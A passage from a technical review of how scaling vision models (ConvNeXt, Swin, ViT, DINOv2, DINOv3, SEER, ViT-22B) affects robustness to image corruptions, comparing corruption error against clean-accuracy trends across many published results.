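ConvNeXt improves steadily, while Swin gains 7.1 points from Tiny to Small and then only half a point from Small to Base. ConvNeXt-S differs from ConvNeXt-T only in depth, and the two larger models add only width. At each step, ConvNeXt's corruption accuracy is 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the ResNet slope predicts from the previous size. Unlike the older ResNets, ConvNeXt does not fall below the trend when it grows wider.

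Design matters at least as much as size in these results. ConvNeXt-T has a slightly lower mCE than Swin-B, with a third of the parameters and lower clean accuracy. Liu, Mao and colleagues also list RVT, a transformer designed for robustness. Its small version has an mCE of 49.4, which matches that of ConvNeXt-S, and its 23 million parameters are less than half as many.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) also found that ConvNeXt became more robust from Base to Large. It then reports results for ConvNeXt-T trained on ImageNet-1k with filters from 3 to 51 pixels wide. The widest filters improved robustness further, though clean accuracy hardly rose, so filter width may partly explain the difference between ConvNeXt and older convolutional networks.

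ConvNeXt's lead over Swin doesn't extend to every kind of altered image. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compared the two designs on computer-generated scenes. Swin did slightly better on partly hidden objects, while ConvNeXt did better with unusual viewpoints and changes in object size.

### How much ImageNet-21k adds at the same size

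Both designs also have versions pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The next table gives their ARES-Bench results at 224 pixels and the change from the versions trained on ImageNet-1k alone.

| Model with ImageNet-21k | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Gain in clean accuracy (points) | Fall in mCE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 84.6 | 43.7 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8 | 40.4 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
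| ConvNeXt-L | 86.6 | 36.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Swin-S | 83.3 | 49.4 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Swin-B | 85.1 | 43.6 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Swin-L | 86.3 | 38.7 | no comparison | no comparison |

The extra data lowers mCE by 5.5 to 10.8 points. In both families the larger models benefit more, which agrees with Djolonga and colleagues' finding that size and data reinforce each other. The gain comes from more training as well as new images. Pretraining ConvNeXt takes 90 passes through about 14 million images, so the network processes more than three times as many images as in its 300 passes through ImageNet-1k.

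ConvNeXt-S with ImageNet-21k and ConvNeXt-L without it have nearly the same clean accuracy, 84.6% and 84.3%. Their mCEs are 43.7 and 44.6, and the small gap in clean accuracy can explain that difference. The extra data therefore helps ConvNeXt about as much as quadrupling its size. The comparison also counts against the strong form of the claim, because the network with four times the parameters is no more robust at nearly equal clean accuracy.

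The largest version, ConvNeXt-XL, has 350 million parameters. Liu, Mao and colleagues report an mCE of 38.8 for it, higher than the 36.3 in the table for the smaller ConvNeXt-L. Resolution probably explains the difference, because they tested their ImageNet-21k models at 384 pixels and the table's figure for ConvNeXt-L is at 224. At 384 pixels, ConvNeXt-B has an mCE of 43.1 and ConvNeXt-L has 40.2, so ConvNeXt-XL is still the best of the three. Going from 224 to 384 pixels raises mCE by 2.7 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.9 for ConvNeXt-L, while clean accuracy rises by about one point for each. MAE's ViT-H also has a higher mCE and higher clean accuracy at higher resolution.

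### ARES-Bench: more architectures and the severity curves

ARES-Bench covers 55 models. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude from an average over ten test sets that a larger model is usually more robust than a smaller one of the same architecture. They mention ViT-L as an exception because its average is slightly below ViT-B's under ordinary training on ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-C alone, however, ViT-L is slightly better, with an mCE of 64.6 compared with 65.7 for ViT-B, even though its clean accuracy is 0.6 points lower.

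The effect of size differs between two other transformer families. In T2T, which gradually merges neighbouring patches before the main network, mCE falls from 53.2 to 49.8 and then 48.0 as the model roughly triples in size. In XCiT, which computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches, mCE barely changes across three sizes (49.9, 49.5 and 49.8), even though the parameter count quadruples and clean accuracy rises by 0.6 points.

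Liu, Dong and colleagues also plot accuracy against corruption severity for each family. Typical models rank similarly at all five severities, and larger models generally do better under severe corruptions as well as mild ones. In CNS-Bench, by contrast, the ranking of models depended on strength.

The curves flatten at high severity for models with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. These models rely more on shapes, which may survive heavy corruption better than textures. Their overall results are usually worse, though. For example, adversarial training raises ConvNeXt-L's mCE from 44.6 to 59.3. Size still helps adversarially trained ConvNeXts, whose mCE falls from 63.5 for Small to 59.3 for Large. XCiT also improves with size under this training, from 71.5 to 68.0, so its flat result under another training recipe is not a fixed property of the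 architecture.

### The fall in mCE per point of clean accuracy

The table compares the families trained only on ImageNet-1k. The last column is a separate calculation that extrapolates from the smallest model in each row using the ResNet slope of 1.474.

| Family | Approximate size increase | Gain in clean accuracy (points) | Fall in mCE (points) | Fall per point gained | Predicted fall per point |
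|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S to XCiT-L | 4× | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Swin-T to Swin-B | 3× | 2.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-L | 7× | 2.2 | 8.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MAE, ViT-B to ViT-H | 7× | 3.3 | 17.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Supervised, ViT-B to ViT-H | 7× | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| T2T-14 to T2T-24 | 3× | 0.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

For an ordinary model at this level of accuracy, mCE should fall by about three points for each point gained in clean accuracy. Five of the six families did better than predicted, which mildly supports the strong form of the claim.

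Swin and ConvNeXt exceed the trend by only 0.5 and 1.3 points of corruption accuracy. Different random seeds could produce gaps that small, and a slightly steeper slope would account for them. The two highest ratios are the least reliable because they divide by a gain of only 0.8 points. If the supervised ViTs had gained 0.7 or 0.9 points instead, their ratio would be 6.4 or 5.0. T2T and the supervised ViTs are about two points of corruption accuracy above the trend, which chance could also explain.

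The MAE family has the clearest excess, about five points of corruption accuracy. Clean accuracy alone would explain this only if the slope were 2.4. However, this family also starts from the weak ViT-B, so its ratio reflects both the benefit of size and the weakness of the starting model.

The choice of family matters more than these differences in slope. At about 83% clean accuracy, mCE is 54.9 for Swin-S, 49.5 for ConvNeXt-S and 41.3 for the supervised ViT-H. The ViT-H has over 12 times as many parameters as either of the other two, but size does not explain the 5.4-point gap between ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S.

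### Training augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

ConvNeXt, the supervised ViTs and the MAE models during fine-tuning all use RandAugment at the same strength. RandAugment changes brightness and contrast, as ImageNet-C does, and its sharpness operation can blur an image slightly. The recipes also use mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. ConvNeXt's recipe also erases random rectangles. None of these closely imitates the noise, fog or JPEG corruptions. The recipes omit AugMix and DeepAugment, which Paul and Chen describe as designed explicitly for the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C.

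The overlap is a serious problem when comparing new models with old ones. Liu, Mao and colleagues found that a modern training recipe alone raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. But in their robustness table, they compare ConvNeXt-T with a ResNet-50 trained using the older recipe, so the drop in mCE from 76.7 to 53.2 reflects both a new design and a new recipe.

Comparisons within a family are safer, because all sizes are trained with the same image distortions. A larger network might still learn more from those distortions, as the EfficientNets did with RandAugment. ImageNet-C̄, a later test set whose corruptions are deliberately unlike those of ImageNet-C, helps to check this. From ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, mCE on ImageNet-C falls by 12% and the error on ImageNet-C̄ falls by 14%, from 40.0% to 34.4%. Size helps at least as much on the less familiar corruptions, so overlap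 between the training distortions and the test corruptions probably does not cause the improvement.

Pretraining can also overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (2022) found that ViT-B models pretrained to sharpen, denoise or enlarge degraded images were generally more robust than models pretrained to fill in masked patches. The degradations closely resemble ImageNet-C's blur, noise and pixelation. DINO and MoCo v3 train a network to respond similarly to differently altered versions of an image, and the alterations usually include blur and colour changes. *MultiMAE* reports mCEs of 45.5 for DINO and 46.2 for MoCo v3.

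MAE pretraining uses no image distortions beyond random cropping, mirroring and masking. The MAE ViT-B is then fine-tuned for 100 passes with RandAugment, while the supervised ViT-B is trained for 300, which may explain part of the MAE ViT-B's higher mCE. This difference can't explain why MAE catches up at larger sizes, because the MAE ViT-L and ViT-H get only 50 passes with RandAugment, compared with 200 for their supervised counterparts.

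### Recipes that change with size

Even with fixed images and augmentations, the training recipe often changes with model size. ConvNeXt randomly skips layers during training to limit overfitting, and the maximum skip rate rises from 10% for Tiny to 50% for Base and Large. The recipe can also determine whether a larger model is more accurate on clean images. In He and colleagues' supervised ViTs, clean accuracy rises from 82.3% for ViT-B to 83.1% for ViT-H with a running average of the weights, but falls from 82.1% to 80.9% without it.

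The size comparisons above date from 2021 to 2024. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) is newer and keeps the images fixed, but it uses only one model size, ViT-S, and 100 ImageNet classes. It compares fine-tuning an MAE with training new networks to copy the MAE's attention patterns. When training stopped early, the copying networks looked less robust than the fine-tuned MAE on newly collected photographs and drawings. With the full training schedule, the gap nearly closed in two of three runs.

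Ponnock concludes that robustness develops later than accuracy. Stopping every model after a fixed number of passes, or as soon as clean accuracy levels off, could therefore make a model that learns slowly look less robust than it would become. But the conclusion depends on the measure. Ponnock's ratio of accuracy on shifted images to accuracy on ordinary ones rose with longer training, while effective robustness, which is measured relative to a fitted trend, fell.

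## Self-supervised models up to 7 billion parameters

Large models usually learn more from datasets bigger than ImageNet-1k, but people can label only a limited number of images. Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, and it has produced vision transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. Researchers have tested several of these models on ImageNet-C, mostly without fine-tuning.

### How the DINO models learn

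Much of the evidence comes from DINOv2 and DINOv3, two series of vision transformers from Meta. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained two copies of a network together, a student and a teacher. Each copy receives a different crop of the same image and converts it into probabilities over a large set of unnamed categories, which take shape during training. The student's weights change so as to reduce

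$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_k p_t(k)\,\ln p_s(k)$$

where $p_t(k)$ and $p_s(k)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to category $k$. For a given teacher output, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match it. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. A second loss of the same form hides some patches from the student and compares the two networks' outputs at those positions.

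Neither loss uses labels, but ImageNet still influenced the choice of training images. Oquab and colleagues collected 1.2 billion images from the web and selected those most similar to images in several existing datasets, including ImageNet. The final training set has 142 million images.

### The linear-probe test

After pretraining, the network's weights stay fixed. For an image $x$, the network outputs a list of numbers $f(x)$, called features. A linear probe computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes,

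$$z=W f(x)+b$$

and chooses the class with the highest score. Training on clean ImageNet images sets only $W$ and $b$. The fixed network and its probe then classify the ImageNet-C images without further training.

Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, train a probe with about 4.1 million weights on the 4,096 features from their largest network, which has 6.7 billion weights. They train each probe for ten passes through ImageNet under 30 combinations of settings, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the clean validation images. ImageNet-C contains altered copies of those images, so the selection is not fully independent of the test and gives all the models a small advantage.

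The probe adds little random variation. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) retested three DINOv2 models in *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* and obtained mCEs within 0.1 points of the original values.

### Linear-probe scores and fine-tuned scores

The same pretrained model can have very different mCEs under linear probing and fine-tuning. With a linear probe, the MAE ViT-H has a clean accuracy of 76.6% and an mCE of 61.4. He and colleagues fine-tuned the model and measured a clean accuracy of 86.9% and an mCE of 33.8.

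Fine-tuning changes every weight, so the network can develop features that separate the classes. A probe can only combine features from pretraining, which MAE learns in order to reconstruct pixels. MAE's fine-tuning recipe also includes RandAugment, whereas Siméoni and colleagues train their probes with random cropping.

A fixed correction can't convert one kind of score into the other, because fine-tuning helps some models more than others. It raises the MAE model's clean accuracy by 10.3 points but the largest DINOv2 model's by only 2.0, from 86.5% to 88.5%. Oquab and colleagues do not report ImageNet-C results for the fine-tuned DINOv2 model. That version's higher clean accuracy should lower its mCE, but fine-tuning can also reduce effective robustness, as Andreassen and colleagues found on a re-collected test set.

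A model's distance from the clean-accuracy trend may be easier to compare across protocols. Starting from MAE's linear-probe result, the ResNet slope of 1.474 predicts a corruption accuracy of about 75% after fine-tuning, compared with the 73% estimated from mCE. The change in clean accuracy therefore accounts for the whole difference between the two MAE scores, though one model can't show that this holds in general.

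### DINOv2 from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters

Oquab and colleagues tested four model sizes at 224 pixels. The table's corruption accuracies are estimated from mCE, and the last column is extrapolated from ViT-S along the ResNet slope.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Corruption accuracy (%) | Predicted from ViT-S (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 57 | none |
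| ViT-B | 86 | 84.5 | 42.7 | 66 | 65 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 86.3 | 31.5 | 75 | 70 |
| ViT-g | 1,100 | 86.5 | 28.2 | 78 | 71 |

mCE falls at every step, and by 26.2 points overall as the parameter count rises about 50-fold. This clearly supports the weak form of the claim about scale.

The series also seems to support the strong form. ViT-g is 7 points above the trend that starts at ViT-S, a larger gap than in any family trained only on ImageNet-1k. Clean accuracy could explain the improvement only if the slope were 2.4.

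Results on ImageNet-V2 give no sign that mistakes in the ImageNet labels are capping clean accuracy and hiding some of the larger models' progress. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 is well below any such cap, and it rises from 70.9% for ViT-S to 78.4% for ViT-g. That is an increase of 0.40 in the logit, the same as on the original validation images.

Training method can matter as much as size. iBOT, the method DINOv2 builds on, produced a ViT-L with 82.3% clean accuracy and an mCE of 43.9 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. DINOv2's ViT-L is the same size, but its mCE is 12.4 points lower. Even DINOv2's ViT-B, with less than a third of the parameters, has a slightly lower mCE than the iBOT model. The difference in mCE between the two ViT-L models is almost exactly what the trend predicts from their clean accuracies, so the better training made the model more accurate in general but added little effective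 robustness.

### Smaller models that imitate a larger one

Oquab and colleagues trained only the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-g, from scratch. They then trained the three smaller models to reproduce its outputs, a technique called distillation, so the smaller models' scores reflect ViT-g's training as well as their own size.

Oquab and colleagues also trained a ViT-L from scratch to measure the effect of distillation. The last column of the table averages results on difficult photographs, artistic renditions and sketches, and excludes ImageNet-C.

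| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average on shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | from scratch | 84.5 | 69.5 |
| ViT-L | distilled from ViT-g | 86.3 | 74.5 |
| ViT-g | from scratch | 86.5 | 77.0 |

Distillation improves the smaller models, which hides part of the benefit of size. The trend suggests that ViT-L's mCE would be about 37 instead of 31.5 without the 1.8 points of clean accuracy it gained from distillation. Its gap to ViT-g would then be about 9 points instead of 3.

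Distillation can also exaggerate the evidence that larger models are more robust than their clean accuracy predicts. It closed 90% of the gap between ViT-L and ViT-g on clean images, but only two-thirds of the gap on shifted images. A distilled model can therefore match its teacher's clean accuracy while remaining less robust, which makes the teacher look unusually robust by comparison. This may explain much of the difference between ViT-L and ViT-g, where mCE falls by 3.3 points while clean accuracy rises by only 0.2.

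Comparing only the three distilled models avoids this problem, because they share a teacher. ViT-L is still 5 points above the trend that starts at ViT-S. But this result shows how well networks of different sizes can copy a much larger one, and the smallest may be at a particular disadvantage.

Zhang and colleagues found that larger teachers produced less accurate students when they distilled ViT-S from three DINOv2 models using only ImageNet-1k images. The students' average accuracy on 12 specialised datasets was 85.8% with ViT-B as the teacher, 82.2% with ViT-L and 80.6% with ViT-g. They suggest that information is lost when a small network has to match a much longer list of features. The official DINOv2 ViT-S reached 87.6% with ViT-g as its teacher, so the problem may be smaller with Oquab and colleagues' method and data.

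Zhang and colleagues also distilled larger models from ImageNet-1k images. The table compares their mCEs with those of the official DINOv2 models, which used 142 million images.

| Model | Official DINOv2 mCE | mCE with ImageNet-1k only | Teacher for the ImageNet-1k version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 54.3 | 50.5 | ViT-B |
| ViT-B | 42.8 | 38.6 | ViT-L |
| ViT-L | 31.4 | 29.9 | ViT-g |

At every size, the version trained on less than 1% as many images has the lower mean corruption error (mCE). The ViT-L trained on the smaller set has an mCE within two points of that of ViT-g, which has nearly four times as many parameters. The models trained on the smaller set still benefit indirectly from the 142 million images, because their teachers were trained on those images.

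Zhang and colleagues' comparison with DeiT shows how much the teacher matters. DeiT trains vision transformers on labelled ImageNet-1k images, here with a convolutional network as the teacher. Its ViT-B has an mCE of 46.1, compared with 38.6 for the ViT-B distilled from DINOv2. The two models are almost the same size and were trained on the same images. The distilled DINOv2 model's higher clean accuracy (84.9% compared with 83.4%) explains about two-thirds of its improvement in corruption accuracy.

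### DINOv3 and Web-DINO at 7 billion parameters

DINOv3, released in August 2025, extends the DINOv2 method to 6.7 billion parameters. Siméoni and colleagues began with about 17 billion public Instagram images and selected 1.7 billion to cover a wide range of subjects evenly. They added images similar to those in chosen datasets, along with several public datasets. ImageNet-1k alone supplies 10% of the training batches. As with the Instagram ResNeXts, the training images may contain some of the same kinds of corruption as the test images.

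Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with eight other models, all with fixed weights and linear probes. They used images of 448 or 512 pixels, depending on patch size, so that every model received 1,024 patches. The last column of the table, calculated separately, gives each model's estimated corruption accuracy relative to a line of slope 1.474 through Web-DINO, another self-supervised model with 7 billion parameters.

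| Model | Pretraining | Parameters (billions, approximate) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Distance from line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | images only | 6.7 | 88.4 | 19.6 | +4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-g | images only | 1.1 | 87.3 | 24.1 | +2 |
| Web-DINO | images only | 7 | 85.9 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Franca | images only | 1 | 84.8 | 40.0 | −4 |
| Perception Encoder | images and text | 1.9 | 89.3 | 22.7 | −1 |
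| SigLIP 2 | images and text | 1 | 89.1 | 30.0 | −6 |
| AIMv2 | images and text | 3 | 87.9 | 29.5 | −3 |
| EVA-CLIP | images and text | 18 | 87.9 | 33.0 | −6 |
| AM-RADIO | imitation of several models | 1 | 88.0 | 27.1 | −1 |

DINOv3 has the lowest mCE of the nine. It has six times as many parameters as DINOv2's ViT-g, and its mCE is 4.5 points lower. Based on DINOv2's result, the trend predicts a corruption accuracy of about 83% for DINOv3, and its estimated accuracy is slightly above 84%. The difference of about one point is too small to be good evidence for the strong form. DINOv3 also trained on more than ten times as many images, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from parameter count.

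Web-DINO allows a better comparison of the effects of size and training. Siméoni and colleagues describe it as an attempt to scale DINOv2 to 7 billion parameters without careful selection of the training images. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3, but its mCE is 11.6 points higher. It also does worse than DINOv2's ViT-g, which has about a sixth as many parameters.

DINOv2's ViT-L, an even smaller model with 300 million parameters, comes close to Web-DINO. It has 86.3% clean accuracy and an mCE of 31.5, compared with Web-DINO's 85.9% and 31.2. However, the ViT-L result is from the 224-pixel test, and ViT-g's mCE fell from 28.2 in that test to 24.1 in the later one. If ViT-L improved by the same amount, its mCE would be about 27, clearly lower than Web-DINO's, although Web-DINO is more than 20 times its size.

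Higher resolution may not be the only reason ViT-g improved. Siméoni and colleagues used a version of ViT-g with four extra input tokens, called registers, that keep global information out of the image patches. Higher resolution raised mCE for MAE and ConvNeXt. DINOv2's pretraining ends with a short stage at 518 pixels, which may help it handle larger images.

The choice of training images probably explains much of Web-DINO's weakness. Oquab and colleagues trained ViT-g on selected images and, separately, on an equal number of random web images for the same number of steps. Clean accuracy was 85.8% with the selected images and 83.3% with the random ones. The gap was much larger on ImageNet-A, where accuracy was 73.9% and 59.4%, respectively. Siméoni and colleagues found a similar gap in clean accuracy, with 87.2% for their data mixture and 84.8% for raw images.

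These gaps of about 2.5 points in clean accuracy match the one between DINOv3 and Web-DINO. Based on the trend between clean and corruption accuracy, a gap of this size accounts for 5 or 6 points of the 9-point difference in their corruption accuracy. The cause of the remaining 3 or 4 points is unclear, because neither data-selection experiment included ImageNet-C and DINOv3's training differs in other ways.

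### The smaller DINOv3 models

Siméoni and colleagues distilled all the smaller DINOv3 models from the one with 6.7 billion parameters. They report ImageNet-C results only for the largest model, but other tests may indicate how robustness varies with size across the family. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with corrected labels, on artistic renditions of the same classes, and on ObjectNet.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Corrected labels (%) | Artistic renditions (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
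|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 78.6 |
| ViT-7B | 6,716 | 90.4 | 91.1 | 79.0 |

From ViT-S to ViT-L, accuracy rises much more on renditions and ObjectNet than on ordinary images. The final eightfold increase in size, from ViT-H+ to the 7-billion-parameter model, adds only 1.1 points on renditions and 0.4 on ObjectNet. If corrupted images follow the same pattern, ViT-H+ would have an mCE only slightly above the larger model's 19.6.

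This would not show that extra parameters stop helping at 840 million, because ViT-H+ learned from the larger model and might be less robust without it. Someone choosing a model to run may still not need 7 billion parameters, even if training ViT-H+ well required a teacher that large.

### Models trained on images and text

Image-text models learn to match pictures with their captions. In Oquab and colleagues' 224-pixel test, the ViT-G from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, had 86.2% clean accuracy and an mCE of 45.3 after training on 2 billion captioned images. DINOv2's ViT-L is several times smaller but has almost the same clean accuracy and a much lower mCE, 31.5. DINOv2's ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, has lower clean accuracy than OpenCLIP's ViT-G but also a lower mCE.

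OpenCLIP is more accurate than DINOv2's ViT-g on sketches and on artistic renditions, where it classifies 87.8% of images correctly, compared with 78.8%. Training on captions may therefore help a model recognise objects in different styles without making it equally resistant to noise or blur.

More recent image-text models have narrowed the gap on corrupted images. Perception Encoder's mCE is 22.7, which is lower than the 24.1 of DINOv2's ViT-g but higher than DINOv3's 19.6. On clean images, Perception Encoder is 0.9 points more accurate than DINOv3, and SigLIP 2 is 0.7 points more accurate. Their lead almost disappears on ImageNet-V2, where both score 81.6% and DINOv3 scores 81.4%. DINOv3's advantage on corrupted images is much larger, especially over SigLIP 2.

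Size does not explain the differences among these models. EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters, the most of any model in the comparison with an ImageNet-C result (ViT-22B has none). AIMv2 has the same clean accuracy with a sixth of the parameters, and its mCE is 3.5 points lower. AM-RADIO is even smaller and has almost the same clean accuracy, and its mCE is 5.9 points lower than EVA-CLIP's. The models' training differs too much to conclude that the extra parameters made EVA-CLIP less robust.

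DINOv3's low mCE may be due to its training objective. DINO training usually teaches a network to ignore blur and colour changes, while training a network to match images to captions encourages this less directly. AM-RADIO fits this explanation, since it was trained partly to imitate DINOv2 and has a lower mCE than three of the four image-text models.

The objective can't fully explain the differences in mCE. Perception Encoder learns from captions and still reaches a low mCE. Franca, a self-supervised model trained on public datasets, has the highest mCE of the nine, 15.9 points above DINOv2's ViT-g, which is about the same size.

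## Models of 10 and 22 billion parameters

SEER, a convolutional network with 10 billion parameters, and ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 21.7 billion, are both larger than DINOv3. Both were published with results for smaller models of similar design. ViT-22B has a published ImageNet-C result, but SEER's tests on shifted images don't include ImageNet-C.

### SEER and its shifted test sets

In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained SEER on a billion random, unlabeled public images from Instagram. Like DINO, the training method, SwAV, teaches the network to place differently altered versions of an image in the same unnamed categories. The network saw each image about once. The researchers then fine-tuned all its weights on ImageNet for 15 passes.

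A smaller SEER with 693 million parameters was trained on the same images and fine-tuned in the same way. The larger one has the same number of layers but is much wider. The table also includes a 693-million-parameter network trained with SwAV on ImageNet alone.

| Test set | 693M, ImageNet (%) | 693M, Instagram (%) | 10B, Instagram (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet with corrected labels | 87.4 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
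| ImageNet-V2 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| ObjectNet | 44.7 | 54.3 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 28.0 | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Artistic renditions | 42.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Sketches | 32.0 | 40.2 | 45.6 |

On every test, accuracy rises with size, but the 14-fold increase in parameters adds less than the change from ImageNet to Instagram images.

These sets test whether a model recognises objects in new photographs, unusual poses or other artistic styles. None of them adds noise, blur, fog or compression to its images, so progress on them does not guarantee progress on corruption. OpenCLIP's ViT-G, for example, beat DINOv2's ViT-g on sketches and renditions but had a much higher mCE. If SEER followed the ResNet slope of 1.474, its 1.3-point gain in clean accuracy would raise corruption accuracy by three or four points, but this is only a prediction.

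Two of Goyal and colleagues' other tests come closer to measuring robustness to corruption. One is Copydays, in which a model has to match an altered picture to its original among about 10,000 others. The alterations include blur, inserted material, and printing and scanning. The smaller SEER scored 86.5 out of 100, and the best version of the larger one scored 90.6. Part of the gain may come from resolution, because the larger model received images of 384 pixels and the smaller one received 224. The task also uses no class labels, so the scores can't be converted into classification accuracy on corrupted images.

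The other test uses photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, many of them blurred or badly lit. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose only from 78.1% to 78.9%. Both models had trained on pictures from the same cameras, so the test measures how well they classify poor pictures of a familiar kind.

### ViT-22B and its smaller relatives

In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained ViT-22B for about three passes through a version of JFT with about 4 billion images and 30,000 classes. They augmented the images only by random cropping and mirroring, so they did not deliberately imitate any ImageNet-C corruption during pretraining.

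ViT-22B gets most of its added parameters from wider layers. It has 48 layers with 6,144 features per patch, while ViT-e, the previous largest model, has 56 layers with 1,792. ViT-22B also computes the attention and feed-forward halves of each layer in parallel. It rescales some of the signals inside attention because training without this rescaling became unstable at around 8 billion parameters.

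The table gives linear-probe results at 224 pixels. The researchers trained the probes for ten passes through ImageNet, with mild cropping and mirroring.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ObjectNet (%) | Renditions (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 56.0 | 82.5 | 52.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 86.7 | 78.6 | 63.8 | 89.9 | 68.0 |
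| ViT-g/14 | about 1,000 | 88.5 | 81.1 | 68.8 | 92.3 | 77.5 |
| ViT-G/14 | 1,843 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 91.7 | 78.8 |
| ViT-e/14 | 3,926 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 94.3 | 81.6 |
| ViT-22B | 21,743 | 89.5 | 83.2 | 74.3 | 94.3 | 83.8 |

Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues conclude that accuracy on shifted images rises "in line with the improvements on ImageNet", except on ObjectNet, where accuracy keeps rising from ViT-e to ViT-22B although ImageNet accuracy has almost stopped rising. These two models trained on the same data, so comparing them is the best test of the effect of size. The next table shows what ViT-22B adds under four ways of adapting the models to ImageNet.

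| Adaptation | ImageNet (points) | ImageNet-V2 (points) | ObjectNet (points) | Renditions (points) | ImageNet-A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | +0.3 | +0.6 | +2.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Fine-tuning at 384 pixels | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.1 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Matching images to text | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.7 | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| JFT labels converted to ImageNet labels | +1.8 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +4.6 |

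The fine-tuned models have the same clean accuracy, 90.4%, but the larger one scores four points higher on ObjectNet. Any trend line based on clean accuracy would predict the same ObjectNet score for both. The gap is almost the same at 560 pixels. Together, these results are good evidence that size can improve robustness to unusual poses and backgrounds by more than clean accuracy predicts. On ImageNet-V2 and renditions, the models differ by less than one point.

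Unlike the models in the other rows, those in the last row of the table were not trained on ImageNet. Their log odds of a correct answer rise by about 0.10 on ImageNet and 0.11 on ObjectNet, no more than an ordinary trend would give. Part of the ObjectNet surplus in the other rows may therefore arise because models adapted to ImageNet have little left to gain on that dataset, partly because some of its labels are wrong.

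### The ImageNet-C result

Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues used ImageNet-C to test a version of ViT-22B fine-tuned at 384 pixels. It labels 83.7% of corrupted images correctly, averaged over 16 corruption types at five severities. ViT-L/32, the ordinary smaller model in the same comparison, labels 70.1% correctly. The 13.6-point gap is weak evidence of the effect of size, because ViT-L/32 also has larger patches and was trained differently.

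Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested transformers at some of the missing sizes. Their ViT-L/32 with JFT pretraining reached 70.9%, close to the 70.1% here. This suggests that the two studies are roughly comparable, even though one averages over 19 corruption types and the other over 16. The last column of the table gives each model's distance from the trend line through the ResNets.

| Model, pretrained on JFT | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Distance from ResNet line (points) |
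|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 84.1 | 67.7 | +4.6 |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 87.1 | 76.1 | +5.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 632 | 88.3 | 78.7 | +4.5 |
| ViT-22B | 21,743 | 90.4 | 83.7 | +3.7 |

ViT-22B makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images than any of the smaller transformers, which supports the weak form of the claim about scale but not the strong form. Extrapolating from ViT-H/14 along the ResNet slope gives a corruption accuracy of 83.8% at ViT-22B's clean accuracy, almost exactly the measured value. With 34 times as many parameters as ViT-H/14 and many more training images, ViT-22B is still only about as robust as its clean accuracy predicts.

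This estimate has two weak points. It extends the line about three points beyond the clean accuracy of the best ResNet. It also uses the 90.4% clean accuracy of a version fine-tuned with a different loss function, because the paper gives no clean accuracy for the version tested on ImageNet-C. An error of half a point in clean accuracy would shift the prediction by about one point.

The method of fine-tuning also affects corruption accuracy at this size. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues added components designed to make a model's confidence more reliable. These raised corruption accuracy from 70.1% to 71.3% in ViT-L/32, but two versions of them lowered it from 83.7% to about 81% in ViT-22B. The researchers added the components to ViT-22B only during fine-tuning, because repeating the pretraining would have cost too much, and they suspect this is one reason accuracy fell.

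### Comparison with human observers

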